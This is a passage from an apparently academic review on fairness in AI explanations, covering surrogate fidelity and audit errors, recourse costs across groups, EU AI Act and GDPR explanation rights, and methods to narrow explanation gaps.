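Equally good explanations could still lead to unequal decisions. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, showed photographs of skin diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians. The doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The AI gave no reasons for its suggestions, so the study tested advice rather than explanations.

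Before seeing the AI's advice, both kinds of physician were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The AI was about equally accurate on all skin tones, and its advice improved the accuracy of both groups by more than 33%. But among the primary-care physicians, the accuracy gap between light and dark skin widened.

The study doesn't establish why, but these physicians may have found it harder to tell good advice from bad on skin they knew less well. Those who saw mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin when working alone. The same problem could affect explanations, because a reviewer has to know what a disease looks like on a particular patient to notice that the AI has highlighted the wrong spot.

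Explanations might expose 60% of errors for all patients, while doctors recognise 80% of the exposed errors on light skin and 50% on dark skin. If the model makes 20 errors per 100 patients in each group, 10.4 would remain on light skin and 14 on dark skin. Fourteen errors also remained for women when explanations exposed half as many errors about them as about men. A hospital could therefore make its explanations equally faithful for all groups and still leave more diagnostic errors uncorrected in one of them.

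The same people could also face several disadvantages at once. Popoola and Sheppard describe a "double jeopardy" in medicine, where the groups most exposed to discriminatory predictions also get the least reliable explanations. Suppose a model is wrong for 30% of one group and 20% of another. If explanations help doctors correct 60% of the errors in both groups, the error rates fall to 12% and 8%, a gap of 4 percentage points. If they help doctors correct only 30% of the errors in the first group, its error rate falls only to 21%, and the gap is 13 points.

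Evidence is mixed on whether less accurate predictions and worse explanations usually affect the same group. In the Adult census data, models were less accurate for men, and LIME's explanations were also less faithful for them. In the retinal photographs, detection rates differed widely between ethnic groups, but the heat maps hardly differed. Popoola and Sheppard also cite research on image classification in which heat maps for men were less precise and matched the relevant features less well. An organisation can't assume it knows which group has both problems.

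### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given real reviewers explanations whose fidelity differed between groups of people. The studies above varied whether there was an explanation, which words it highlighted or how much bias it showed. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* varied the patient instead. In that trial, 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, either a white man or a Black woman, and then used an AI system to plan treatment.

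Combining these designs would answer the question. Researchers could take a set of cases, some with wrong predictions, and prepare an accurate and a misleading explanation for each. Half the reviewers would see mostly accurate explanations for men and mostly misleading ones for women, and the other half would see the reverse. If the sex with mostly accurate explanations got better decisions in both groups of reviewers, the cause would be the explanations, not the difficulty of the cases or the reviewers' prejudices. The set would also need plenty of correct predictions, because otherwise reviewers who rejected every prediction would seem good at catching errors.

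If the effect were as small as the 2.3 points that the heat maps recovered for biased models, such a study would need around 7,000 independent judgements with each kind of explanation to detect it reliably. A smaller study could still reveal a lot by recording where reviewers look, as *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* did with physicians treating simulated sepsis patients. Designers would need to change how they present the misleading explanations if reviewers never looked at them, or prioritise making them more accurate if reviewers studied and believed them.

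## What auditors can wrongly conclude about discrimination

Reviewers judge one decision at a time, but auditors want to know how a model treats whole groups. An auditor who has a list of the model's decisions and each applicant's group can measure the demographic parity gap without an explanation, by subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) studies audits that use only such a list.

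Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021) note in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* that people who rely on explanations may lack the information to measure a model's fairness directly, and would have to judge it from the explanation. For example, a lender might keep its model secret but give a regulator a short formula that imitates it. The regulator can then run the formula on a set of applicants and compare the formula's approval rates for each group.

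Dai and colleagues consider a surrogate to preserve group fairness if its demographic parity gap is within a small tolerance of the model's. A surrogate with too large a gap makes the model look more discriminatory than it is, and one with too small a gap makes it look less so.

### How far the surrogate's gap can be off

Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the two gaps differ by exactly the difference between the groups' mean signed errors. For one applicant, the signed error is +1 if the surrogate approves and the model refuses, −1 if the surrogate refuses and the model approves, and 0 if they agree. With B(x) for the model's decision, E(x) for the surrogate's and ε(x) for the error,

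E(x) = B(x) + ε(x)

Averaging this within each group and subtracting group 2 from group 1 gives

surrogate's gap = model's gap + (mean error in group 1 − mean error in group 2)

The first equation holds for any surrogate, because ε is whatever difference remains, although the researchers present it as valid for surrogates that imitate the model closely. Averaging only over people who would repay gives a similar equation for equal opportunity, which compares approval rates among those people alone.

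Suppose the model approves 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2:

| | Model approves | Surrogate approves | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 58% | −2 points |
| Group 2 | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Difference | 20 points | 8 points | −12 points |

An auditor who saw only the surrogate would report less than half of the real gap.

A surrogate can hide a gap in approval rates even when its fidelity is equal across groups. For example, a different surrogate of the same model might agree with it for 90% of each group. In group 1, where the model approves 60%, all the surrogate's errors turn approvals into refusals, so it approves 50%. In group 2, where the model approves 40%, all its errors turn refusals into approvals, so it also approves 50%. The model's 20-point gap is then missing from the surrogate.

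Errors in opposite directions can arise unintentionally. In an example by Dai and colleagues, a model requires a score above 6 from one group and above 5 from the other. If the groups are the same size, a surrogate with a single cut-off will set it at about 5.5. If scores are also spread evenly from 0 to 10 in both groups, the model approves 40% of the first group and 50% of the second, while the surrogate approves 45% of each. The surrogate's fidelity is 95% for both groups, even though it replaces the model's two cut-offs with one.

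Conversely, a surrogate can be much less accurate for one group and still show the right gap in approval rates. If it is perfect for men and wrong about 20% of women, but wrongly approves half of those women and wrongly refuses the other half, the errors cancel out and the gap stays the same.

Fidelity does at least limit how wrong the surrogate's gap can be. A group's mean signed error can't be larger than its error rate, so the gap can't be off by more than the sum of the two groups' error rates. In the table above, if the surrogate is wrong about 2% of group 1 and 10% of group 2, an observed gap of 8 points means the real gap is between −4 and 20 points. With 99% fidelity in both groups, the uncertainty would be only 2 points either way.

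Anyone who publishes a surrogate should report its mean signed error for each group as well as its fidelity. Calculating that error requires the original model's decisions, and anyone who has those can measure the parity gap directly. An auditor without those decisions has to rely on the lender or a trusted tester for the error figure.

### The errors in real data

Balagopalan and colleagues found only small differences between groups in mean signed error. In the three datasets with two groups, the difference was at most 2 points for every surrogate they tested. A difference of that size would hardly matter for the income and reoffending models, whose parity gaps were 16 to 22 points. But the intensive-care models had parity gaps of only 1.4 and 2.0 points, so a 2-point difference could double the gap or erase it.

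A large gap between groups in one kind of error doesn't imply a large gap in the other. For LIME's explanations of the neural network on Adult, agreement differed by 20.6 points between men and women, but mean signed error differed by only 0.8. An auditor who compared average predicted probabilities would therefore have got nearly the right answer.

The 0.8 refers to probabilities, so counting predicted high earners could give a very different result. The network predicted a high income for about 25% of men, and LIME disagreed with its decisions for at least 20.6% of men. Depending on the direction of these errors, LIME could have predicted a high income for anywhere from about 4% to 46% of men. An auditor would need the signed error in decisions, which the published results don't include.

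SHAP always shows exactly the right amount of discrimination, because its scores add up to the prediction, even when it blames the wrong features.

### Reading discrimination from attributions

An auditor might look for discrimination by checking whether the protected attribute has a high score. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) showed in *Explainability for fair machine learning* that a score of zero doesn't rule out discrimination. They retrained a neural network on the Adult dataset until changing a person's sex no longer affected the prediction. The score for sex correctly fell to zero, but the parity gap fell only from 19.3 to 18.4 points. The network now relied more on marital status and family relationship, which reveal much of the same information, and it made the same prediction as before for over 98% of people.

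Begley and colleagues propose dividing the parity gap among the features. Each feature's contribution is, in effect, its average SHAP score in one group minus its average in the other. The contributions add up to the gap in average predicted probability, so the total still shows the gap even if the score for sex is reduced to zero.

If SHAP is less faithful for one group, its attributions still add up to the correct total, but the breakdown by feature is wrong. Suppose a model penalises group 2 only for its postcodes, and SHAP wrongly assigns most of that penalty to income. The table shows average scores in percentage points.

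| | Accurate scores | Scores unfaithful for group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode, group 1 | +5 | +5 |
| Postcode, group 2 | −5 | −1 |
| Income, group 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Income, group 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Gap due to postcode | 10 | 6 |
| Gap due to income | 0 | 4 |

The auditor would correctly find the 10-point gap but attribute 4 points of it to income, which many people consider a legitimate reason to refuse a loan.

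*Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) argues that a similar SHAP decomposition by Lundberg is neither sufficient nor necessary for proving demographic parity. For example, two features could contribute +5 and −5 points to the difference between groups and leave no overall gap. The paper instead compares how SHAP attributions are distributed in each group, which can reveal differences that cancel out in the total. This comparison also depends on the attributions being equally faithful for both groups.

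### Treating worse explanations as evidence of a biased model

*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) bases a SHAP test for discrimination on the hypothesis in its title. The hypothesis is plausible, but an auditor who finds biased explanations has to assume the converse, that biased explanations come from a biased model. Zhao, Wang and Derr (2023) make this inference in *Fairness and Explainability*, where they consider a model biased if its explanations are better for one group than for another.

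They measure quality by masking the feature with the highest score and checking whether the prediction is still correct. An explanation scores 1 if the prediction goes from right to wrong, 0 if nothing changes and −1 if it goes from wrong to right. They count the top K percent of explanations as high-quality and compute two gaps:

ΔREF = |share of group 1 with high-quality explanations − share of group 2|

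ΔVEF = |average quality of group 1's high-quality explanations − average for group 2's|

These gaps can have causes other than a biased decision process. The attribution method may pick the wrong feature more often for one group. The model may use one decisive feature for men and several overlapping ones for women, so that masking a single feature rarely changes a woman's prediction. A wrong prediction can't score 1, so if the model is right for 90% of men and 70% of women, perfect attributions could still produce a gap.

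Equally good explanations across groups don't show that a model is free of discrimination. If a lender's model penalised women for their sex, and the attributions correctly ranked sex as the most important feature for every applicant, the explanations could be equally good for women and men.

The problem appears in the researchers' results on German Credit, where they compared an ordinary neural network with three methods for training fairer models, including their own, CFA. Gaps are in percentage points.

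| Model | Demographic parity gap | ΔREF | ΔVEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 39.8 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| Reduction | 24.6 | 16.1 | 23.6 |
| Reweight | 20.5 | 7.2 | 16.7 |
| CFA | 7.2 | 10.0 | 12.9 |

An auditor who used only the explanation gaps would choose the ordinary network, which has by far the largest difference in approval rates. The explanation gaps varied a lot between runs, so their exact ranking is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues intend their measures to complement ordinary fairness measures, and the results in this table are a good reason not to use their measures alone.

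### Whether explanations can certify fairness

Popoola and Sheppard go much further and claim that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness". They call explanations fair if, among people with the same task-relevant features, the distribution of explanations doesn't depend on the protected attribute. Their central proposition is that for any method that sees only a model's inputs and outputs, there are two models, one fair by this definition and one unfair, whose explanations have identical distributions.

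The proof sketch doesn't establish the proposition. It describes two models that get the same explanation for every case the auditor tests. But the definition concerns only the explanations, so on those cases both models must pass or both must fail. The proposition could still be true if only the overall distributions of explanations matched and the explanations went to different groups, but an auditor could then tell the models apart by comparing the groups.

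The sketch then switches from the proposition to a different claim, that a model can treat people unfairly even though its explanations look fair. This second claim is true and more important. The argument also assumes that the cases the auditor tests differ from those the model decides in practice. An auditor with a reliable record of real decisions doesn't face that problem.

The survey also overstates some of the earlier work. Its introduction credits a 2020 paper by Anders and colleagues with an impossibility proof, but it later says the same paper demonstrated a vulnerability. It also says Begley and colleagues compared explanation quality between groups, which they didn't do. And it says post-hoc audits provide a "lower bound on procedural fairness". A lower bound would guarantee a minimum level of fairness, which is the opposite of what the survey argues. The audits don't provide a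 lower bound on unfairness either, because a surrogate can exaggerate a gap as well as hide it.

No finite set of tests shows what a model does with every other input, and an explanation adds its own errors. A company under audit can also make its explanations misleading on purpose, so a reassuring explanation from the company is weak evidence that its model does not discriminate.

Whether an auditor needs causal assumptions depends on the question. Measuring the demographic parity gap doesn't require them. Neither does changing "female" to "male" on an application to see whether the decision changes, which anyone who can run the model can do. Finding out whether the applicant would have got the loan if she had been born a man is much harder and does require causal assumptions, because her income and occupation might have been different too. Deciding which features are proxies for sex also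 requires them.

### Using explanations as leads

Explanations can still improve an audit, especially if the auditor chooses what they describe. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) used credit records to simulate the regulation of a lender. The lender's model used over 500 features, but the regulator saw only a linear description based on a few of them. The regulator could restrict the lender to models whose description looked acceptable.

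| Regulation | Approval gap between non-minority and minority applicants |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 points |
| Only simple, fully transparent models | 3.5 points |
| Description of the model's average behaviour | 0.9 points |
| Description focused on differences between groups | close to 0 |

The description that best summarised the model overall was not the best one for finding discrimination. This is encouraging evidence that a regulator can reduce a real gap with incomplete information, but it comes from one lending application and a simulated lender.

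Testing a model directly is a safer way to find out what it does than relying on feature attributions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing on some questions about the behaviour of models as flexible as neural networks. Running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for the question can do better. A high attribution for postcode therefore doesn't prove that postcode caused a refusal, but it gives auditors a reason to change the postcode and see whether the decision changes.

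*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) builds an audit around such a test. It scores each application twice, once as submitted and once with the suspected proxies for protected attributes neutralised, and flags the decision if the outcome changes. A linear explanation only shows what contributed to the change, so an error in it can't create or remove a flag. The audit misses any proxy that isn't on its list, but attributions could suggest candidates to add, such as marital status in the network that no longer used sex.

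Direct tests can mislead too. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested five language models on hiring, lending and medical triage and found no demographic difference that survived correction for multiple testing. The largest effect came from a candidate's position in the list. The paper recommends using several formats and a planted control, which is a known effect that the audit should detect. Auditors could check surrogates the same way, by building a model with a known 20-point gap and measuring how much of it the surrogate shows.

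## What unequal explanations cost the people who are decided about

A refused applicant needs different information depending on how they want to use the explanation. To find a mistake, they have to see the values that went into the model. To contest the decision, they need to know the main reasons for it and the part the model played. To get a different answer next time, they need to know which changes would be enough.

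In its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) asks companies to disclose the specific data they used and how it led to the result. Without this information, people can't tell whether they have grounds for a complaint. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) makes a similar point about claims for compensation in a 2025 manual for businesses.

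An accurate explanation can still leave a person with no way to change the decision. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) tested credit models on data from 30,000 credit-card customers. They found that some models gave certain people no way to get approved, because one feature recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. A faithful explanation would let someone wrongly recorded as having defaulted correct the record, but someone who had defaulted could only learn that the refusal was permanent. They suggest recording only recent defaults instead.

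### The distance to a different decision

Recourse is a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing things about themselves that they can change. Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, measure its cost as a distance:

r(x) = smallest d(x, x′) among all x′ that the model approves

Here x is the refused person's record, x′ is a changed version of it, and d is the effort of changing x into x′. The recourse gap is the difference in average r between two groups, counting only the people the model refuses.

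Suppose a lender approves every applicant who scores 600 or more, and refused applicants average 585 in group A and 560 in group B. The lender correctly tells all of them that each €100 in savings adds one point.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall | 15 points | 40 points |
| Savings needed | €1,500 | €4,000 |

The explanations are equally faithful, clear and easy to act on, but following them costs the average applicant in group B €2,500 more.

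A worse explanation would add to that cost. If the letters to group B wrongly gave an old car loan as the reason for refusal, an applicant might spend €1,000 paying it off early, apply again, and be refused a second time because they were still 40 points short. The total cost would then be €5,000.

Correct advice can also fail, as Ustun and colleagues point out, because a short list of changes leaves out the model's other features, which the applicant may alter without knowing it. Someone who closes two credit cards on the letter's advice might also shorten their credit history and lose the points they gained.

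Advice can also go out of date when the lender retrains its model. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) simulated this over several rounds of decisions, using a method by Gupta and colleagues that is meant to equalise recourse. In one run, refused applicants at first had to raise one of their two feature values to be approved. Fifteen rounds later, they had to lower both. Anyone who had followed the original advice would have moved in the wrong direction. People who need to make larger changes are more exposed to this, because they are more likely to be still making them when the model changes.

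### Gaps in credit data

The largest gap that Ustun and colleagues report concerns young adults, who often lack the credit history to get loans and so are scarce in lenders' data. The researchers trained one model on 112,500 people and another on the same data without the 14,380 people under 35. They set both models to approve 10% of people, then computed the smallest change that would get each refused person approved. They measured each change by its largest percentile shift in any one feature, so a value of 0.25 means that any successful plan moves at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more.

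For young adults, the median cost was 0.14 under the model trained on everybody and 0.66 under the one trained without them. The difference was smaller for other ages. Because the models were linear, the researchers could calculate the lowest-cost change exactly, so a bad explanation method can't have caused the gap. The model itself was harder for young adults to satisfy when they were left out of the training data.

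The 0.14 may be too optimistic, though, because the researchers assumed that people could change everything except their age and number of dependents. For one 28-year-old, the changes that would help under the model trained on everybody included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none, which no lender would want to recommend.

How much applicants must change to get approved can differ by sex, even if the model isn't given anyone's sex. Ustun and colleagues found this in the German Credit dataset, among men and women with the same true outcome and similar predicted risk. In a matched pair they use as an illustration, both applicants could get approved by getting a telephone and asking for a smaller, shorter loan. The man would have had to settle for 23% of the amount he wanted, over 21 months, and the woman for 12%, over seven months. The method counts her result as a success,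 although it is debatable whether someone who gets about an eighth of a loan has obtained it.

Gupta and colleagues tried to shrink such gaps on four datasets by retraining the models with a penalty for unequal distances. With the more flexible of their two kinds of model, the gap shrank by 51% to 100% on the training data but only by 23% to 55% on new data. With the linear kind, it shrank by 52% to 90% on the training data and by 0% to 29% on new data. Accuracy fell by at most 1%.

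They also developed a version for black-box models, which reduced the gap on new data by 14% to 100%, but these figures are less reliable. For logistic regression on one of the credit datasets, the gap fell by 20% on the training data and 100% on new data. This looks like luck, since the test set had only about 200 people and the gap counts only those who were refused. They also had to estimate the distances with LIME. If LIME fits one group worse than another, as it did in several of the tests described earlier, part of the measured gap is measurement error.

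### When equal distances hide unequal effort

If two applicants are both 15 points short, the recourse gap between them is zero when measured in points. Each needs €1,500, but if one can save €300 a month and the other €100, the first can apply again in five months and the second in fifteen.

A better cost function would take this into account, but it is hard to find one. For the lists of changes they show to applicants, Ustun and colleagues propose a cost based on how far up the population a person already is. If a change takes someone from percentile Q to percentile Q′ of a feature, its cost has the size

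log[(1 − Q) / (1 − Q′)]

The formula gives higher costs to moves near the top of the distribution, on the idea that progress is harder there. For income, the cost is 0.69 for going from the 90th to the 95th percentile, 0.11 from the 50th to the 55th, and only 0.05 from the 5th to the 10th. The formula therefore treats a raise as easiest for the people with the lowest incomes, who may well find it hardest, so a group that is poorer on average could appear to have easier recourse than it does.

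Features also affect one another. A better-paid job raises a person's income and makes it easier to save, so a single step can earn points for both. Distance formulas that add up the changes one by one don't account for this, so they overstate the effort required of people with access to better jobs and understate the advantage those people have over everyone else.

The average can also move in the wrong direction, because it covers only refused applicants. Suppose three people in group B are 10, 40 and 70 points short, an average of 40. The lender lowers the cut-off by 10 points. The first person now gets the loan and the other two are 30 and 60 points short, which makes the average 45. Everybody is better off, but recourse appears to have become harder for the group. The average is similarly misleading if researchers leave out people who have no recourse at all. An auditor should therefore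 look at the share of each group that the model refuses, the share of those refused who have no way to get approved, and the full range of changes the rest would need to make.

*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) compares opportunities rather than distances. Among people who received the same decision, it tests whether each group has the same opportunities to get the other one. This avoids having to quantify how difficult each change is, but somebody still has to decide which opportunities are realistic.

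Group averages also can't show whether two similar people get similar advice. One applicant might be told to save €500 while a nearly identical one is told to find a guarantor, because the model's decision boundary is irregular and the smallest change that would reverse the decision differs between them. *Fairness and Robustness of Contrasting Explanations* (Artelt, 2021) studies this unfairness between individuals and proposes recommending plausible changes instead of the closest ones. A plausible change would give the applicant a record that resembles those of real applicants, which should also rule out some of the stranger advice. However, it can require more of the applicant because it isn't necessarily the smallest change.

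### Whether the explanation is at fault

Popoola and Sheppard treat unequal recourse as a special case of unfair explanations, and they criticise an earlier survey for treating it as a matter of costs. In their example of the two loan applicants, the inequality comes from the lender's model and the applicants' finances, which account for the 40 points.

Gupta and colleagues give a good reason why better advice can't close such a gap. A lender could in theory equalise the effort required by recommending harder changes to group A, but its members could ignore the advice and make the easier ones. Only a change to the model can bring group B closer to approval.

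They also reject the objection that this lowers the bar for disadvantaged people, because the objection assumes that the bar was in the right place. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that any particular bar is in the wrong place. Repayment records could help settle this. If people in group B with scores of 580 repay as reliably as people in group A with scores of 600, the model underrates group B, and moving the boundary corrects that. If they default more often, moving it gives loans to people who can't afford them, which could leave them worse off than a refusal.

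The explanation is responsible for a narrower cost, which one can calculate separately:

excess cost = cost of following the advice − cost of the cheapest change that works

| | Following the advice | Cheapest change that works | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | €1,500 | €1,500 | €0 |
| Group B, best advice | €4,000 | €4,000 | €0 |
| Group B, advice that misses a cheaper route | €4,000 | €2,500 | €1,500 |

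If the advice doesn't work, the effort counted should include whatever the person still has to do afterwards. The explanations are unequal if following them takes one group more effort than another beyond what the easiest successful change would require. If the easiest change itself is harder for one group, that inequality is in the model or in the world.

None of the recourse studies above reports excess cost by group. It would be easy to compute for a linear model, because the method by Ustun and colleagues takes under a tenth of a second per person to find the lowest-cost change or prove that none exists. There is no such guarantee for a black-box model that a researcher can only approximate locally. The researcher can compare the advice with the lowest-cost change found so far, but the true excess may be larger because a lower-cost change may exist.

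### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The organisation that uses the system has to provide it. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. It applies only to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

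Probably no one can use this right yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, so papers that give August 2026 for those rules are out of date. A consumer manual that the Sozialministerium (2025) published before the change gives 2 August 2026 as the right's starting date.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the regulation did not postpone. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, still lists 2 August 2026 as the date most of the Act began to apply. On this reading, an applicant could already demand an explanation.

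Read literally, however, two other provisions mean that Article 86 doesn't bind any lender yet. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so a lender could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk before December 2027. The amended Article 111 is a greater obstacle. If a high-risk system was in use before that date, the Act applies to its operator only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Every credit model in use today meets the first condition, so a lender that keeps its current model unchanged may stay exempt after 2027. Public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, since the right applies from 2026 and would otherwise have nothing to apply to.

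### Data protection law and US credit notices

For now, people in the EU can probably get more from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about a woman whom an algorithm had rated too unreliable for a small phone contract, the EU Court of Justice recognised a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Dun & Bradstreet had refused to give her the details, partly to protect its trade secrets. According to BEUC, the judgment requires the company to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually used to reach the result, in enough detail for her to exercise her other rights, such as contesting the decision.

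The word "actually" matters for post-hoc explanations because a surrogate that reaches the model's answer for a different reason describes a procedure the company did not use. So the judgment seems to require faithfulness, and high fidelity alone might not satisfy it.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes priority where the two overlap. The AI Act adds most where a person bases a decision on a model's output, as when a loan officer follows a risk score. BEUC wants official guidelines to connect the Act's right to an explanation with the right to complain to a supervisory authority. It also wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, which would help people who don't know they can ask.

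According to Ustun and colleagues, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to send rejected applicants a notice with the principal reason for the denial. The notice may contain nothing applicants can act on. The reason given could be a default from years ago, while the easiest way to get approved is to borrow a little less. The researchers suggest adding a list of changes that would lead to approval. Lenders may resist this, because applicants could pool their lists to work out how a lender's model calculates scores.

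The principal reason can also depend on the method a lender uses to find it. Two lenders with identical models could in good faith send the same applicant different reasons if one used SHAP and the other used integrated gradients.

### Whether the law requires equal explanations

Article 86 and the GDPR judgment, as BEUC reports it, set a standard for each person's explanation, not for how explanations compare between people. Suppose a lender's letters give the wrong main reason to 200 of 1,000 refused women and 50 of 1,000 refused men. Each of those 250 people could argue that their own letter is inadequate. But if every letter gave the right main reason, and only the men's letters also explained how to get approved, the women would probably have no claim under either rule.

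Requiring clear explanations could reduce some inequalities between readers, depending on the standard of clarity. If the person who receives an explanation must be able to understand it, a lender would have to do more for applicants with little schooling or a different first language. If it only has to be clear to an average consumer, a standard letter might be enough even when many people in one group can't follow it.

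Discrimination law does compare groups. BEUC mentions it as a way to challenge the decision itself, for instance if an applicant suspects that a model penalised her for her sex or age. The recourse gap fits this kind of claim best because it comes from the model. A claim about the explanation would be more unusual. EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage without a good justification. Using the same explanation method for everyone could qualify if it gave women the wrong reason four times as often as men.

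The claimants would have to show that this put women at a real disadvantage, and a difference in fidelity might not be enough. Excess cost would be more persuasive evidence because it measures the harm in money or months. The lender could reply that no better method was available, but that would be hard to maintain if a competitor used a method with a smaller gap at a similar price.

An applicant sees only one letter and can't know that other people get better ones. Regulation 2026/1744 offers some help. Public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law may request documents that organisations keep under the AI Act, and the supervisory authority can obtain them from the lender if necessary. The regulation also lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A lender would often need such data to compare its explanations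 between groups. But public bodies can request only documents that exist, and neither Article 86 nor the rest of the amended text in the Official Journal of the European Union expressly requires lenders to make that comparison.

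## Ways to narrow the gaps and what they cost

A lender that finds its explanations are worse for some groups can change the explanation method, the model, or the text that applicants read. Changing the method is usually cheapest because it leaves the lender's decisions unchanged.

### Refitting the surrogate

LIME fits a formula to altered copies of a person's data, and these copies have no group label unless the protected attribute is one of the model's inputs. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore used Just Train Twice, a technique that does not need group labels to fit the formula. It fits the formula once and finds the copies for which the formula and the black-box model make different decisions. It then multiplies the weights of those copies by a constant and fits the formula again. The researchers use groups only to choose the settings, picking those that give the worst-off group the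 highest fidelity.

The second fit gives more weight to regions where the model's behaviour is nonlinear, but it can also make the explanation less local. If the constant is 20, a misjudged copy at distance 2 gets a weight of 0.37 instead of 0.02.

With neural networks, the technique reduced the gaps in AUROC on three of the four datasets, and average fidelity hardly changed. On Adult, the gap fell from 3.0 points to between 1 and 2. On the reoffending data the gap did not improve, but it was only 0.7 points to begin with, and LIME's fidelity was already 99%. Only the improvement on Adult was significant, and only at the 10% level. This is weak evidence against the technique, because with five runs a two-sided test of this kind can't give a p-value below 0.06, even if the gap shrinks every time.

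Switching to another surrogate worked better on the same data. A generalised additive model that imitated the Adult network had a fidelity of 98.8%, compared with 95.7% for ordinary LIME, and a gap of 0.5 points. The benefit was smaller on the law-school data, where the gap fell from 6.6 points to 5.2. A lender should probably compare several surrogates before trying to repair one.

Decision trees learn from real records, so the researchers knew everyone's group and could duplicate minority records until the groups were the same size. This helped little overall. On the intensive-care data, the results looked promising for the tree that imitated the neural network, but the gap widened substantially for the tree that imitated the logistic regression. Balancing the data can't help a surrogate that is too simple to describe both groups, as the example with two opposite slopes showed.

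Dai and colleagues proposed a penalty in 2021 that makes LIME's formula reproduce the model's demographic parity gap. LIME would then minimise

misfit + λ₁ × complexity + λ₂ × |model's parity gap − formula's parity gap|

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the last two terms. Suppose two formulas are equally complex. One has a misfit of 0.04 and gets the parity gap wrong by 0.06, and the other has a misfit of 0.07 and gets it wrong by 0.01. With λ₂ at 0.5, LIME chooses the first formula (0.070 against 0.075). With λ₂ at 1, it chooses the second (0.08 against 0.10) and accepts a worse fit in return for a more accurate parity gap.

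They tried this on a neural network trained on the COMPAS data and called the results promising, but offered the idea mainly to start a discussion. The penalty would help an auditor who has to judge discrimination from the surrogate, but it doesn't ensure equal fidelity, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. It also requires the protected attribute as an input, since otherwise LIME's copies can't be divided into groups to compare.

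### Retraining the model

Popoola and Sheppard use GESD, their measure of unequal explanation stability, to choose a model. Their method, FEU (Fairness-Explainability-Utility), trains a population of neural networks with different settings and scores each on AUROC, demographic parity gap and GESD. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the networks with the best trade-offs, combines and mutates their settings, and repeats. For each network in the final set, the researchers find the largest weighted shortfall among the three scores, then pick the network for which that shortfall is smallest.

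The table compares the GESD of FEU with that of three methods that aim for fair decisions but ignore explanations. A lower GESD is better.

| Dataset | FEU | Adversarial training | Reduction | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Students, Portuguese | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Students, mathematics | 0.004 | 0.07 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Reoffending | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.007 |

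Reweighing, which changes the weights of the training examples to offset bias, did best on three datasets and tied with FEU on the fourth, although it isn't designed to equalise explanations. This is probably because the model trained with it was a logistic regression, which is easier to explain consistently than a neural network. FEU had the higher AUROC on three of the four datasets, by 2 to 6 points.

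FEU did beat adversarial training, the only other method with a neural network, on all four datasets. But the study didn't compare FEU with a network chosen in the same way without the GESD objective, so it is unclear how much that objective contributed. FEU can use it to adjust only the learning rate, the number of training rounds and the cut-off for a positive decision. If SHAP and LIME explain the predicted probability, as they usually do, the cut-off can't affect their stability.

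On the reoffending data, a statistically significant difference in stability remained after the optimisation (p = 0.002), though a difference of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 may be too small to matter. The search also takes a lot of computation. To score one network, FEU uses both SHAP and LIME to explain its predictions for 100 people and several altered copies of each. With ten copies per person, that is 2,200 explanations per network.

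CFA, the earlier method by Zhao and colleagues, changes training more directly by penalising a network when its internal representations of the two groups differ. The penalty applies both to complete records and to records with the most important feature masked. If the representations are similar in both cases, masking should affect the groups' predictions similarly.

Compared with an ordinary network, CFA reduced the gap in the share of people with high-quality explanations from 4.5 to 2.0 points on the reoffending data, from 8.7 to 4.7 on one student dataset, and from 9.6 to 6.1 on the other. On German Credit, the gap more than doubled. The gap in average quality among those explanations hardly changed on the first three datasets and grew on German Credit. Accuracy rose on all four datasets, but the gaps varied so much between runs that some of the improvement in them may be due to chance.

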